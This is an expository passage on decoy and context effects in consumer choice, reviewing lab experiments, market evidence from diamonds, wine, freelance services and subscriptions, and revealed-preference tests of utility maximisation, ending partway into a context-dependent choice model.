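The decoy effect is probably uncommon in ordinary shopping, because a shop would have to stock a product that almost nobody wants, and its customers would have to see why that product is inferior and be nearly undecided between the other two. People also disagree about which product is inferior. Brendl and colleagues designed a scarf fabric as a decoy, but when they asked people to compare it directly with the target, 47 percent preferred the decoy or could not decide. Marketing researchers still worry about this gap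 between experiments and shops, and *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) treats context effects as a representative case of it.

The conditions are easier to meet when sellers describe products with a few numbers, as they often do for phone contracts or insurance. Even then, the decoy will have little effect on customers who already have a clear favorite. One reliable exception is enough to refute the claim that regularity is a general law of choice, so how often the effect occurs matters more for forecasting sales than for testing that claim.

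### Sizes and colors

Other animals, including honeybees and hummingbirds, show the attraction effect, so it cannot require numerals. Brendl and colleagues proposed that the effect depends on whether people can perceive an attribute as an amount. They call size a quantitative visual attribute and color a qualitative one. A shopper can see that one bottle is twice as large as another, but not that green is twice as much as red.

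In the first experiment, about 1,500 people looked at a photograph of olive oil bottles and chose one to buy. They knew that larger bottles cost more, and that bottles of the same size cost the same even if one contained less oil. The target and competitor were a large bottle and a small one, both full. The decoy was a partly empty bottle of either size.

The large bottle's share rose from 42.5 percent without a decoy to 69.9 percent with a partly empty large bottle beside it. A partly empty small bottle raised the small bottle's share from 57.5 to 80.1 percent. Brendl and colleagues calculated these shares after excluding the 24 people who chose a decoy. But even if all 24 had seen the large decoy, the large bottle's share of all choices would have been about 67 percent, so the results clearly violate regularity. The effect also appeared when the bottles had price tags and when the competitor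 stood between the target and its decoy.

Brendl and colleagues also found attraction effects with other quantitative attributes. Their experiments with quantitative attributes, including the olive oil studies, had 4,602 adults online and 237 people in a laboratory. One experiment used a game on a pool table painted black and white. Players won if the ball stopped on white, and a larger white area meant a larger prize. Each person chose among a small table that was mostly white, a large table with more white but also more black, and a decoy. The large table's relative share was 42 percent with a large decoy and 32 percent with a small one.

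Every menu included a decoy, so choices violate regularity if the absolute shares of the two targets add up to more than 100 percent. Their relative shares, which exclude the 83 people who chose a decoy, add up to 111 percent. Including those people reduces the total to between 104 and 107 percent, depending on which decoy they chose. The violation of IIA is clear, but the evidence against regularity is weaker than the relative shares suggest.

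The distinction between quantitative and qualitative attributes doesn't explain every earlier failure. The shaded part of a wheel is an amount, but the wheels produced no attraction effect. Frederick and colleagues' studies may have been too small to detect an effect of the size that Brendl and colleagues found. The pool-table result compares decoys for opposite sides, so each decoy moved choices by only five or six points. The estimated effect for the $33 gamble on a wheel had a margin of error of about nine points.

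### Repulsion effects

A repulsion effect occurs when a decoy makes people less likely to choose the target and more likely to choose the competitor. Frederick and colleagues found one significant case, in which Volvic water's share fell from 70 to 52 percent when the menu also included "Duck Fart Spring Water." Brendl and colleagues then found repulsion effects in all three of their experiments with qualitative attributes, which had 6,005 participants.

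| Options | What was wrong with the decoy | Target's relative share without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf fabrics | A less attractive pattern | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Company logos | Uneven letter spacing | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Arrow signs | A distorted arrow | 40.3% | 31.5% |

Brendl and colleagues suggest that when the target and decoy share a feature, such as color, people put them in the same category and let the decoy's faults lower their opinion of the target. For example, a badly spaced logo might make everything in the same typeface look worse. They did not test this explanation.

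The similarity effect, in which an option that resembles the target takes some of its buyers, could explain the scarf result, even though Brendl and colleagues excluded people who did not prefer the target to the decoy in a direct comparison. It cannot explain the other two results, because only 1.5 percent of the people who saw the decoy logo chose it, and only 0.2 percent of those who saw the decoy sign did.

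Repulsion violates regularity too. When the badly spaced logo was added, the competitor's absolute share rose from 45 to 53 percent. A study that finds no attraction effect therefore does not necessarily support the simple model. Repulsion is also a problem for richer models. A model that always predicts a higher share for an option with an inferior neighbor would have predicted the olive oil choices better than MNL but the logo choices worse, so researchers need to know in advance whether a decoy will help the option it resembles or the competitor.

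### Order and layout

Researchers have also disagreed about how to arrange the options. Some have found that the effect disappeared or reversed when a table made it harder to compare one attribute across options, or when the competitor was between the target and decoy. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* notes that reversals have also occurred in tasks such as picking the largest shape, when the shapes were arranged in a triangle.

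Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities together in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. A journal accepts the plan for a registered report before the researchers collect the data, so a disappointing result cannot prevent publication. The experiment had 2,293 participants, about 2,000 of whom chose from menus of three. The six products included highlighters, laptops and apartments. The 24 conditions combined numbers or bar graphs, two table layouts and all six orders of the options.

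The target beat the competitor significantly in 23 of the 24 conditions and had a smaller lead in the other. On average, people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. The effect was weaker with bar graphs than with numbers, and weakest when the competitor separated the target from the decoy. The layout of the table made no difference overall.

These results concern attributes that people can perceive as amounts, either as numbers or as bar lengths, so they do not conflict with the failures for colors and flavors. The results also varied by product. Hasan and colleagues took two products from an earlier experiment that had found large effects, and these produced significant results in 20 of the 24 conditions. The apartments, laptops and cars, which had new ratings, did so in 11. This difference may partly reflect selection, since the researchers chose the older products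 for their earlier success.

Hasan and colleagues measured only relative shares, which averaged about 60 percent. Each option was the target equally often, so regularity fails if the target's average absolute share is above 50 percent. The absolute share would be above 50 percent unless more than one person in six chose the decoy. When planning the experiment, the researchers expected 5 to 10 percent to choose it, which would make the absolute share 54 to 57 percent. In the weakest condition the relative share was 54.4 percent, so regularity would hold there if as few as 9 percent chose the decoy.

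### Which axiom to drop

Across the literature, IIA fails more reliably than regularity. *Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers on the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. All three effects strongly influenced relative shares, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly influenced absolute shares. An earlier meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (Heath and Chatterjee, 1995), found that choices violated IIA whichever brand the decoy targeted, but violated regularity only when it targeted the higher-quality brand.

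This makes IIA the first axiom to drop. A researcher can drop it and keep regularity by using a nested logit, a mixed logit, or another random utility model. That may be enough for many data sets, and it does not require anyone's preferences to depend on the menu.

But a weak average effect on absolute shares can hide larger violations of regularity, because attraction and repulsion both violate the axiom and partly cancel in an average. Absolute shares are also an insensitive measure when people want the third option, as they often do in compromise experiments. If the target starts at 50 percent and the third option takes 25 percent of all choices, the target's share of the remaining choices has to rise above 67 percent before regularity fails, so the third option could change many people's preferences without producing a violation.

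In other choices, such as those between bottles of olive oil, the decoy raised the target's absolute share by about 20 points or more. No random utility model can fit these results, however many parameters it has. A researcher who expects such menus has to drop regularity too, and let the value of an option depend on the other options available.

The experiments are a poor guide to how often such menus occur, because experimenters usually place a decoy where they expect it to work. In an updated analysis of 57 papers, Cai and Pleskac found that the options came from a small region of the possible combinations of attributes. In their own work, they generated third options from across the whole range, using a game where participants judged how likely rectangles of different sizes were to catch falling balloons. The third rectangle still affected how people rated the other two relative to each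 other, but the direction and size of the effect depended on all three rectangles.

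## Decoy options in real markets

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the options and decides at random who sees a decoy. A shop's records usually show only what each customer bought, so a researcher looking for decoy effects in them has to work out what else was on offer and why some customers saw a decoy and others did not.

### Menus that depend on the customer

If sellers choose menus to suit their customers, sales records can show a decoy effect that does not exist. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food delivery app. Half its users prefer Aki, a sushi restaurant, and half prefer Bella Napoli, a pizzeria. Then Chiyo, an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, joins the app. The app shows Chiyo to 90 percent of the sushi lovers and 10 percent of the pizza lovers.

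Among users who see only the first two restaurants, 10 percent order from Aki, compared with 90 percent of those who also see Chiyo. Chiyo has not changed any orders, even though this difference makes it look like a very effective decoy.

Wang proves that a population of people with fixed rankings could produce any pattern of choices if the menus they face can depend on their preferences. A violation of regularity in market data therefore can't rule out fixed rankings unless the researcher knows how customers came to face their menus.

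Knowing how many people saw each menu helps us tell whether a decoy raised a restaurant's share. In the example, half the users saw Chiyo. Of all users, 45 percent chose Aki from the long menu and 5 percent chose it from the short one, so exactly half prefer Aki to the pizzeria. If everyone saw all three restaurants, Aki's share would be between 45 and 50 percent, because some or all of the 5 percent who chose it from the short menu might have preferred Chiyo. Adding Chiyo therefore cannot have raised Aki's share. But this calculation requires a record of every menu, and many retailers adjust their stock to local tastes without keeping one.

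### Diamonds

Shoppers often disagree about which product is worse, which makes decoys hard to identify. Diamonds largely avoid this problem because buyers judge a stone by its cut, carat weight, color and clarity, and almost everyone ranks each of these the same way. UBC Sauder's *Retailers use ‘decoy effect’ to lure consumers into buying pricier products* (2021) gives the example of a one-carat diamond for $10,000 next to a 1.05-carat diamond for $9,500. If the two are otherwise alike, the smaller stone is a decoy for the larger one. Online prices change constantly, so such pairs appear and disappear.

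Wu and Cosguner (2020), in *Profiting from the Decoy Effect*, tracked the sales of individual diamonds at a leading online jeweler. Each stone can sell only once, so they modeled its sale rate, the chance that an unsold stone sells in the next short period. They assumed that a decoy raises the better stone's sale rate only if buyers notice the decoy. They estimated that buyers notice it 11 to 25 percent of the time, and that the better stone's sale rate is then 1.8 to 3.2 times as high. They also estimated that the effect adds 14.3 percent to the retailer's gross profit.

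Fridman (2023), in *How the Decision Environment Affects Choices and Judgements*, criticizes the study for using data for the market as a whole, which don't show what buyers noticed or even which stones they looked at. If buyers notice a decoy 10 percent of the time and the sale rate then triples, the average rate rises by 20 percent. It rises by the same amount if they notice 20 percent of the time and the rate only doubles. The average alone can't separate how often buyers notice decoys from how much noticing raises sales, so the study's estimates of each rely on the model's assumptions.

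A diamond that beats another on price and quality is also likely to be good value, and it would sell quickly even if the worse one weren't listed. If the model does not fully capture what makes a diamond good value, its estimate of the decoy effect will include some of those sales. Even a real decoy effect need not be a bias, because a buyer who sees a smaller stone at a higher price learns something about the going rate and may sensibly stop searching.

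### Wine

Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, used loyalty-card data from a British grocery chain for August to October 2019. After exclusions, they had 3.6 million wine purchases by 755,158 customers. They knew what each customer paid and measured quality by average ratings from Vivino, a wine review site, but they had no record of the options each customer chose from.

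The researchers inferred the menus from other customers' purchases. If three customers bought three different wines at the same shop on the same day, all three wines went on that shop's menu for the day. The researchers left out wines with fewer than 1,000 recorded purchases and kept only menus of 5 to 20 wines, which left 24,803 menus.

Next, they picked 20 pairs of popular wines that sold about equally well, with one wine cheaper and the other rated higher. For each menu containing a pair, they averaged the prices and ratings of all the other wines and checked whether either wine in the pair was both cheaper and higher rated than this average. When neither was, customers split 50-50 between the two. When the cheaper wine was, it took about 52 percent of the pair's sales, and when the more expensive one was, it took about 51 percent.

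A wine can beat the average of the alternatives on both price and rating without beating any single alternative on both. Suppose a wine costs £8 and has a rating of 3.9, and the other two on the menu cost £6 and £12, with ratings of 3.4 and 4.0. The other two average £9 and 3.7, so the £8 wine is cheaper and better rated than their average. But the £6 wine is cheaper still and the £12 wine has a higher rating, so neither is a decoy.

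Devine and colleagues partly addressed this by counting how many individual wines each member of the pair beat. The cheaper wine did better the more wines it beat. Their estimates imply that beating all the others instead of none would add almost three points to the cheaper wine's share, but less than one point to the more expensive wine's.

The inferred menus also omit any wine on the shelf that nobody bought that day. Devine and colleagues point out that wines nobody wants would be the purest decoys, but add that shops do not stock such wines for long. Omitting the unsold wines probably makes the estimated effect too small, because the researchers classified some menus as having no decoy when they did have one.

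Local taste is a more serious threat and could bias the result in either direction. A shop whose customers like cheap wine may stock a different range from one whose customers don't, which is the problem Wang describes. The regression adjusts for the day of the week, the number of wines, and the average and best prices and ratings on the menu, but not for the shop itself. An analysis that followed each shop as its range changed would be more convincing.

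Frequent wine buyers showed almost no effect, while infrequent buyers showed a clear one. This fits the idea that people with settled tastes ignore decoys. Oddly, though, the difference between the groups is more than ten times as large, in log odds, for menus where the cheaper wine beat the average as for menus where the more expensive wine did. Infrequent buyers may also differ in other ways, such as where they shop.

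### Freelance services

*Dominance Effects in the Wild* (Fridman, Amir and Hansen, 2024) uses logs from Fiverr, an online marketplace for services such as logo design and translation, to look for decoy effects. The logs record the 12 listings on the first page of each category, so researchers know which options buyers were shown. An earlier version of the study, in Fridman's dissertation, covers a year of searches, with 4.3 million pages and 51.6 million listing appearances. Fiverr periodically changed the selection of listings almost at random and shuffled their order for every search.

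Fridman counted one listing as better than another at the same price if it had a higher average rating or more ratings and was not worse on either. By this definition, 93.1 percent of pages contained at least one decoy. Many of these decoys were barely inferior, since 92 percent of listings had an average rating between 4.8 and 5.0.

The analysis compared each listing with itself on different pages. In categories such as translation, where buyers could not sample a seller's work, a listing's odds of selling were 21 percent higher when it beat at least one other listing on the page and lost to none than when it neither beat nor lost to any. In categories such as logo design, where buyers could look at earlier work, the odds did not differ. The effect was stronger when a listing beat several others and when a decoy appeared close to it on the page.

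The page always had 12 listings, so each decoy replaced another listing. Replacing a strong listing with a weak one can raise every other listing's share even under MNL. Suppose a buyer considers only the three $25 listings and is equally likely to choose each. If a listing half as attractive replaces one of them, the share of each of the other two rises from 33 to 40 percent. This increase of a fifth, which requires no decoy effect, is about what Fridman found.

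Fridman answers that the same replacements happened in categories with samples, like logo design, where sales did not rise. This is a good reply but an incomplete one, because swapping in a weaker listing removed less competition in those categories. When a listing lost to another and beat none, its odds of selling were about 27 percent lower than usual in categories without samples and 14 percent lower in those with them. If replacement explained the whole 21 percent increase, sales should still have risen about half as much where samples were available. They did not rise, so replacement probably explains only part of the increase.

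Fridman tested the role of samples in a separate experiment, asking 395 students to choose among three songs described by price and ratings, one of which was a decoy for another. A random half of the students could also listen to the songs. The decoy's target got 58.9 percent of choices from students who saw only the numbers and 40.4 percent from those who could listen. Two songs took turns as the target, so an average above 50 percent violates regularity, and only the students who saw just the numbers exceeded that threshold.

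### Subscriptions

*Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, Kobe University, 2024) reports an experiment that randomized part of the process in a real market. The researchers worked with pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. An artist might offer a basic plan for 300 yen and one with more rewards for 500 yen. A third plan at 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan would be a decoy.

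Kato and colleagues could not add plans themselves, so they emailed 7,584 randomly chosen artists to suggest adding a decoy, and did not email 994 others. Only 4.4 percent of the first group added one, compared with 0.9 percent of the second. To estimate the effect of a decoy, they essentially divided the difference in sales between the two groups by 0.035, the difference in the share of artists who added one. This multiplies any chance difference in sales by almost 29.

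Across all artists, the estimated effect on sales was positive but just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). When Kato and colleagues split the artists by earlier sales, the effect was significant for the middle half but not for the bottom or top quarter. Because they measured sales in natural logarithms, the middle group's estimate of 5.75 means that a decoy multiplied sales by more than 300, although they describe it as an increase of about 5.7 percent.

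The estimate for all artists implies that those who received the email sold about a fifth more than those who did not. The few who added a plan because of the email could hardly have caused such a large gap. It may be due to chance, or the email may have prompted artists to promote their work in other ways. The researchers also dropped more than half of the artists, including those with no sales before or after the email. If the email affected who made any sales, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

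The pattern of sales doesn't look much like a decoy effect either. The number of subscribers rose, but the average payment per subscriber did not change significantly. If fans had switched from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen one, the average payment should have risen. The 1,000-yen plan may also not be a decoy to a fan who wants to give an artist more money.

Kato and colleagues found stronger signs of an effect among artists who had chosen to add a decoy. New subscribers to these artists favored the target over the cheaper plan more than other artists' subscribers did, a difference that had not existed before the decoys appeared. The effect shrank with each additional artist a fan had bought from that month, much as it did for regular wine buyers. But these artists also chose when to add the decoy, and some may have done so while promoting their more expensive tiers.

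An earlier randomized field experiment had found no general attraction effect, although Kato and colleagues believed theirs was the first such experiment. In *No evidence of attraction effect among recommended options*, Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) varied the flights that a travel site recommended at the top of its search results. The site normally recommended the cheapest flight and the fastest. In some searches it also recommended a decoy, such as a flight that cost more than the cheapest and was no faster. Over more than 140,000 searches, the decoy generally did not change how many people booked or which recommended flight they picked. The result was the same on phones and computers, and regardless of how much was at stake.

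This is the cleanest of the market tests because the researchers decided what to recommend. However, travelers could still scroll down to the other flights, and many probably had firm views about price and departure time. Crowdfunding backers choose among unfamiliar rewards. Iowa State University's *Adding a ‘decoy option’ may give extra boost to crowdfunding* reports that decoys shifted preferences toward a more expensive reward by as much as 28 percent. That is the largest figure from eight experiments with 4,000 participants, only some of whom were choosing in a real campaign.

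### How often and how much

Almost every page on Fiverr had a decoy. But only 26 percent of purchases were in categories where buyers couldn't sample the work, and even there a decoy added about five sales for every 10,000 times a listing appeared.

For wine, Devine and colleagues calculate that a shift of 1 to 2 percent toward more expensive bottles would bring in about £19,000 over three months. Each of their menus represents one shop on one day, so this comes to about 77 pence per shop per day. The chain would earn even that only if it could arrange its shelves to favor the expensive bottles. In the data, the shift toward cheap wine was larger than the shift toward expensive wine.

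Diamond buyers don't notice the decoy at least three times out of four, so a count of affected choices would make the effect look minor. But a buyer who does notice it is much more likely to buy, and a diamond can cost thousands of dollars.

UBC Sauder reports that as prices rise, buyers notice decoys less often but react more strongly when they do. If the highest estimate for noticing goes with the smallest reaction, and the lowest with the largest, a decoy raises the average sale rate of cheap stones by 20 percent (a quarter of buyers notice, and their rate rises by 80 percent) and that of expensive stones by 24 percent (11 percent notice, and their rate rises by 220 percent). The overall effect on sales is nearly the same, although buyers of cheap stones notice decoys more than twice as often.

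A wine retailer that forecasts sales with MNL would lose little by ignoring effects of one or two points, especially if it sells mostly to regular buyers. The jeweler has more reason to want a richer model, because changing the price of one diamond can turn another into a decoy. If the true effect is even half the estimated 14.3 percent, a model that treats each stone's appeal as fixed would miss about 7 percent of gross profit.

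## Household shopping and the test of utility maximisation

Sales records rarely list everything on the shelf, but they include prices, which show what else a household could have bought. If a family spends $90, its menu includes every combination of goods that costs $90 or less that week. Economists have used this idea since Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938, and it lets them test whether a single stable ranking explains all of a household's purchases.

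### What a purchase reveals

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears. In March apples cost $2 a bag and pears $1, and she buys four bags of apples and one of pears. In April apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she buys one bag of apples and four of pears.

| Basket (apples, pears) | Cost in March | Cost in April |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), bought in March | $9 | $6 |
| (1, 4), bought in April | $6 | $9 |

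A basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when she could have afforded the other. In March she could have bought the April basket and $3 of extra fruit, so if she prefers more fruit to less, she must prefer the March basket. Her April purchase implies the opposite, so no stable ranking can explain both purchases.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this rule to longer chains. If A is revealed preferred to B, and B to C, the shopper must never buy C when A would cost less. A set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. This result is Afriat's theorem, which Crawford and Tian (2026) restate in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*. Researchers can therefore test for utility maximization without assuming a particular form for the function.

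GARP combines transitivity with the assumption that a household's ranking stays the same from month to month and from budget to budget. A violation could come from a preference cycle, a change in taste or a context effect, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. Studies of groceries must also assume that nothing the household buys elsewhere affects how it ranks groceries, as Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) explain in *Revealed Price Preference*. A family that eats steak in restaurants all December may want less meat at home, and could fail the test for that reason.

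### The size of a violation

Afriat's efficiency index is the score that Dembo and colleagues used for investment budgets, based on how far every budget must shrink before the contradictions disappear. The fruit shopper spent $9 each month and could have bought the other basket for $6. If e is the fraction of each budget that remains, the contradiction disappears when

9e = 6, so e = 2/3.

At that point she can only just afford the other basket, and no longer has money left over. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

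Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, imagine a trader who exploits the shopper. The trader buys each basket in the month when it costs $6 and sells it to her in the month when she pays $9. The money pump index is the trader's profit as a share of her spending:

[(9 − 6) + (9 − 6)] / (9 + 9) = 6/18 = 1/3.

The two indices can disagree because the efficiency index depends on the weakest link in a cycle, while the money pump index adds up all the links. Suppose the March basket would have cost $8.90 in April instead of $6. Shrinking the budgets by about 1 percent now removes the contradiction, so the efficiency index is 0.99. But the trader still makes $3.10 on $18 of spending, so the money pump index is 17 percent.

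### Why random shoppers often pass

Some budgets cannot reveal a violation. If the fruit shopper had $30 to spend in April, she could afford everything she could have bought in March, and more. If she spent the full $30, she could not have afforded her April purchases in March, so her choices could not contradict each other. Budgets are often nested like this in household surveys because incomes vary more than prices.

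Even when budgets cross, the test may be easy to pass. With $9 to spend each month, the shopper violates GARP only if she spends more than two thirds of her money on apples in March and more than two thirds on pears in April. A shopper who divides her money at random has a one-in-three chance of doing each, so she passes the test eight times out of nine.

Adding goods makes the test even easier to pass. In an example by Crawford and Tian, random choices from two budgets pass 82 percent of the time with two goods and 95 percent with three. They prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the pass rate approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows.

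A violation requires a shopper to favor whatever is expensive at the time, as the fruit shopper did in both months. Suppose that between two months half of all products double in price and the rest halve in price. A basket that spreads money evenly across products in either month would cost 25 percent more in the other month. The shopper can't afford either basket in the month they buy the other, so the two purchases can't produce a violation. People who divide their money at random among hundreds of products nearly always spread it evenly enough to avoid one too.

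A high score could therefore mean either that the theory describes shoppers well or that almost any behaviour would pass the test, as Beatty and Crawford (2011) point out in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* To find out which, researchers simulate shoppers who face the same budgets but divide their money at random. They then compare the real scores with the simulated ones, often by taking the difference between the two averages.

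### Violations in grocery records

Echenique and colleagues followed the food purchases of 494 American households for two years, divided into 26 four-week periods. About 80 percent of the households made purchases inconsistent with utility maximisation at least once. But they did so in only about three of the 325 possible pairs of periods on average, and the typical money pump, the amount a trader could extract by exploiting the inconsistency, was about 6 percent of spending, or $13 a month. Violations are therefore very common when measured by the share of households with at least one, but rare when measured by pairs of periods, and the sums involved are fairly small.

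Only three or four of the 494 households simulated to choose at random violated GARP, compared with almost 400 real households. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random choice is a poor benchmark because it can look very rational. The simulated households probably violated GARP less often because they spread their money over all the brands, while real households buy only a few.

Coupons could explain the violations even if shoppers chose consistently. The records contain shelf prices, but some customers paid less, and Echenique and colleagues found that price errors of this size could account for every violation. The errors would have to be a fifth as large for the test to reject consistency in even about 5 percent of the violations. However, the test is designed to reject consistency only rarely.

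*Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases* (Seror, 2024) explains more than 99 percent of the violations in the same grocery data with a richer model, in which shoppers either overreact to options that stand out or pay too little attention to differences. However, Seror chose each shopper's parameters to make the shopper's choices as consistent as possible, so this figure measures how well the model fits those choices, not how well it predicts choices left out of the fitting. Since coupons can explain the violations too, the good fit is weak evidence that shoppers have these biases.

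In *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, Dean and Martin (2011) studied 977 households in Denver and measured the minimum cost of removing all the contradictions in each household's choices. The cost averaged 0.16 percent of spending, but for simulated random shoppers it averaged only 0.45 percent. Dean and Martin conclude that real households were only moderately more rational than random ones.

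Combining the purchases of 30 households and treating them as one shopper raised the cost of violations to about 12 percent, compared with about 8 percent for random shoppers. Pooling people with different tastes produced far larger violations than the households showed individually. A model that gives everyone the same utility function would fit these data badly even if every household were consistent.

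### The same people in a supermarket and an experiment

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain using purchase records and an experiment. The records covered their monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years. In the experiment, each customer made 22 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts. Each account had a 50 percent chance of paying out, and the cash value of a token differed between accounts and changed from one decision to the next.

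The researchers also used a permutation test from *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that a person chooses at random unless there is evidence otherwise. The test keeps her budget for each occasion but shuffles her spending shares between occasions. She counts as an approximate utility maximizer if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled versions score higher than her actual choices.

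| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Average for simulated random choices | 0.635 | 0.847 |
| People with no violations | 28% | 16% |
| Approximate utility maximizers | 77% | 23% |

The average scores are almost the same, but the supermarket score is only 0.10 above the random benchmark, compared with 0.31 in the experiment. The 77 percent of supermarket customers who did not pass the permutation test were not necessarily buying at random. Someone who spends roughly 60 percent of her money on meat every month, whatever the prices, is close to maximizing a simple utility function. But because her months are nearly identical, shuffling them barely changes her score, so she is unlikely to pass the test.

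The correlation between people's two scores was −0.01. People who counted as approximate maximizers in the experiment were no more likely than the others to count as maximizers in the supermarket (22.5 versus 23.1 percent). Three other indices, including the money pump, also showed no significant correlation.

### Is consistency a stable trait?

Economists had suggested that consistency scores measure a general ability to make good decisions, which might help explain why some people are wealthier than others. The missing correlation counts against this idea, but noisy scores would also weaken any correlation, and the supermarket scores are very noisy. When Chen and colleagues compared scores for the same customers from different pairs of years, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.19.

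They also had another 302 customers complete three experimental tasks, dividing money between risky accounts, between themselves and another person, and between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41.

If a single trait explained all these correlations, the correlation between behaviour in the experiment and in the supermarket should be about 0.2. This estimate is rough because the figures come from partly different groups of customers. But with 1,055 people, the result rules out a correlation above about 0.05, so noise alone probably doesn't explain why the expected correlation is missing.

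The correlations between experimental tasks may partly reflect participants' habits in using the same kind of screen. About a quarter of participants chose near the middle whenever the two prices were similar. Of those who did this in the risk task, 45 percent also did it when sharing money with another person, compared with 20 percent of everyone else.

Different things seem to affect consistency in a supermarket. People who shopped more often had higher scores. Customers also bought less meat and more vegetables in spring, so their tastes seemed to change with the season. A customer whose tastes change every spring may look inconsistent even if she chooses sensibly all year. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency is several skills rather than one. Whatever the explanation, a researcher can't use such an experiment to identify people whose shopping will fit a simple model.

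### Predicting choices that violate GARP

Even an axiom that most people break can improve forecasts. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, used data from an experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three investments. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average efficiency index was 0.87. Aguiar and Kashaev then trained Chronos-2, a general forecasting model from Amazon, on artificial choices that all satisfied GARP, and used it to predict each person's last 15 choices from the first 35.

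The training reduced the error by 31 percent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 percent over the next 5, 10 or 15. The comparison was with Chronos-2 before this training, so some of the improvement may come from learning how budgets work, for example that total spending can't exceed the budget. Even so, the assumption of perfect consistency could help predict these people's choices without being true of them.

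### British household spending, 1975–1999

National surveys usually question different households each year, so they can't show whether any one household contradicts itself. Researchers can still use them to test whether a mixture of consistent households could have produced the results. In the fruit example, no consistent shopper spends both more than two thirds of her money on apples in March and more than two thirds on pears in April. If all households are consistent, the share that did the first and the share that did the second can't add up to more than 100 percent. If 60 percent of a town's households did the first and 50 percent did the second, at least 10 percent must have done both and so were inconsistent.

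Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, extend this reasoning to many budgets and goods. They divide each budget into segments, grouping together baskets that are affordable under the same other budgets. They then list every combination of segments that a consistent household could choose, and measure how far the observed shares of households choosing each segment are from the nearest mixture of these combinations. The test allows any mix of preferences that stays the same across the years compared.

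Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to 26,341 observations from the UK Family Expenditure Survey, all from households with a car and at least one child. They used blocks of seven or eight years and divided spending into three to five categories, such as food, services and clothing. The estimated shares fitted a mixture exactly in only 8 of 75 tests, but none of the misfits was statistically significant (the lowest p-value was 0.13).

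Sampling error may explain why small misfits were so common. When prices change only slightly between two years, a pair of shares like those in the fruit example can add up to just under 100 percent in the population, so estimates from a sample will often come out just over 100. In one case the estimated total was 100.6 percent. With seven or eight budgets that cross each other, there are many chances for this to happen.

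Some of the tests were also very easy to pass. For 1993 to 1999, with three categories of goods, budgets crossed in only one of the 21 pairs of years. Three of the four possible combinations of segments were consistent with utility maximisation, so the test checked a single inequality. The test for 1987 to 1993 was more demanding, with 17,880 consistent combinations, and its p-value was 0.74. In simulations with 1,000 households per budget, roughly the size of the real samples, the test detected the largest violations at least 89 percent of the time but often missed smaller ones.

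These results are some evidence that random utility models are adequate for broad categories of spending. They do not support the multinomial logit in particular, because mixtures that violate IIA, such as the commuters choosing between a car and two identical buses, would also pass the test.

### Context effects that leave no trace

A decoy can change what a household buys without causing a violation of GARP. Suppose the fruit shopper returns in March, when prices are the same, and buys two bags of apples and five of pears because the shop has added a tray of bruised apples. Her new basket also costs $9. Each basket is now revealed preferred to the other, but because they cost the same, she counts as indifferent between them under GARP. Her switch would be clear evidence of a context effect if the records included the bruised apples, but they show only what she bought and what it cost.

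Smaller changes can go undetected in the British data too. A shopper who switches from four bags of apples and one of pears to three and a half of apples and two of pears stays in the same segment of her March budget. Kitamura and Stoye point out that a random utility model doesn't restrict how choices are distributed within a segment, so their test can't detect a context effect that only shifts choices within one.

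Grouping products together also hides choices between similar products. In the Chinese supermarket data, the price of meat for each customer was the average shelf price of the meat she bought. If a decoy leads her to buy a $10 steak instead of an $8 one of the same weight, the data show that she bought the same amount of meat at a higher price. In the British data, both steaks count as food. Most decoy experiments concern similar products, such as two beers or two televisions, and these categories combine them. To detect the same effects in household spending, researchers would need to know which individual products were available each time a customer chose.

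## Travel surveys: choices that depend on the rest of the menu

Some travel surveys record the options each person had, which household spending records leave out. Two surveys from the San Francisco Bay Area have become standard test cases for models of choice. One covers 5,029 trips to work in 1990 and the other 3,157 shopping trips. For each trip, the data list the ways the person could have traveled, such as driving alone, sharing a car, taking transit or cycling, and the one they used. Frank Koppelman and Chandra Bhat used both surveys to teach logit models in their manual, *A Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling*.

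The menus differ because some people have no car and others live too far to walk. This variation lets researchers test IIA, and Seshadri and colleagues used it to try out their context-dependent model.

### Deriving the context-dependent model

A model can fit any choice rates at all if each option may have a different utility in every menu. Such a utility always splits into parts:

v(A, M) = a(A)

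+ the sum of b(A, B) over every other option B in M

+ the sum of b(A, {B, C}) over every pair of other options in M

+ similar terms for larger groups.

Here a(A) is A's own value, and b(A, B) is the amount that B's presence adds to or subtracts from it. The pair term is the joint effect of B and C beyond their separate effects. MNL includes only the first line, and the context-dependent model includes the first two.

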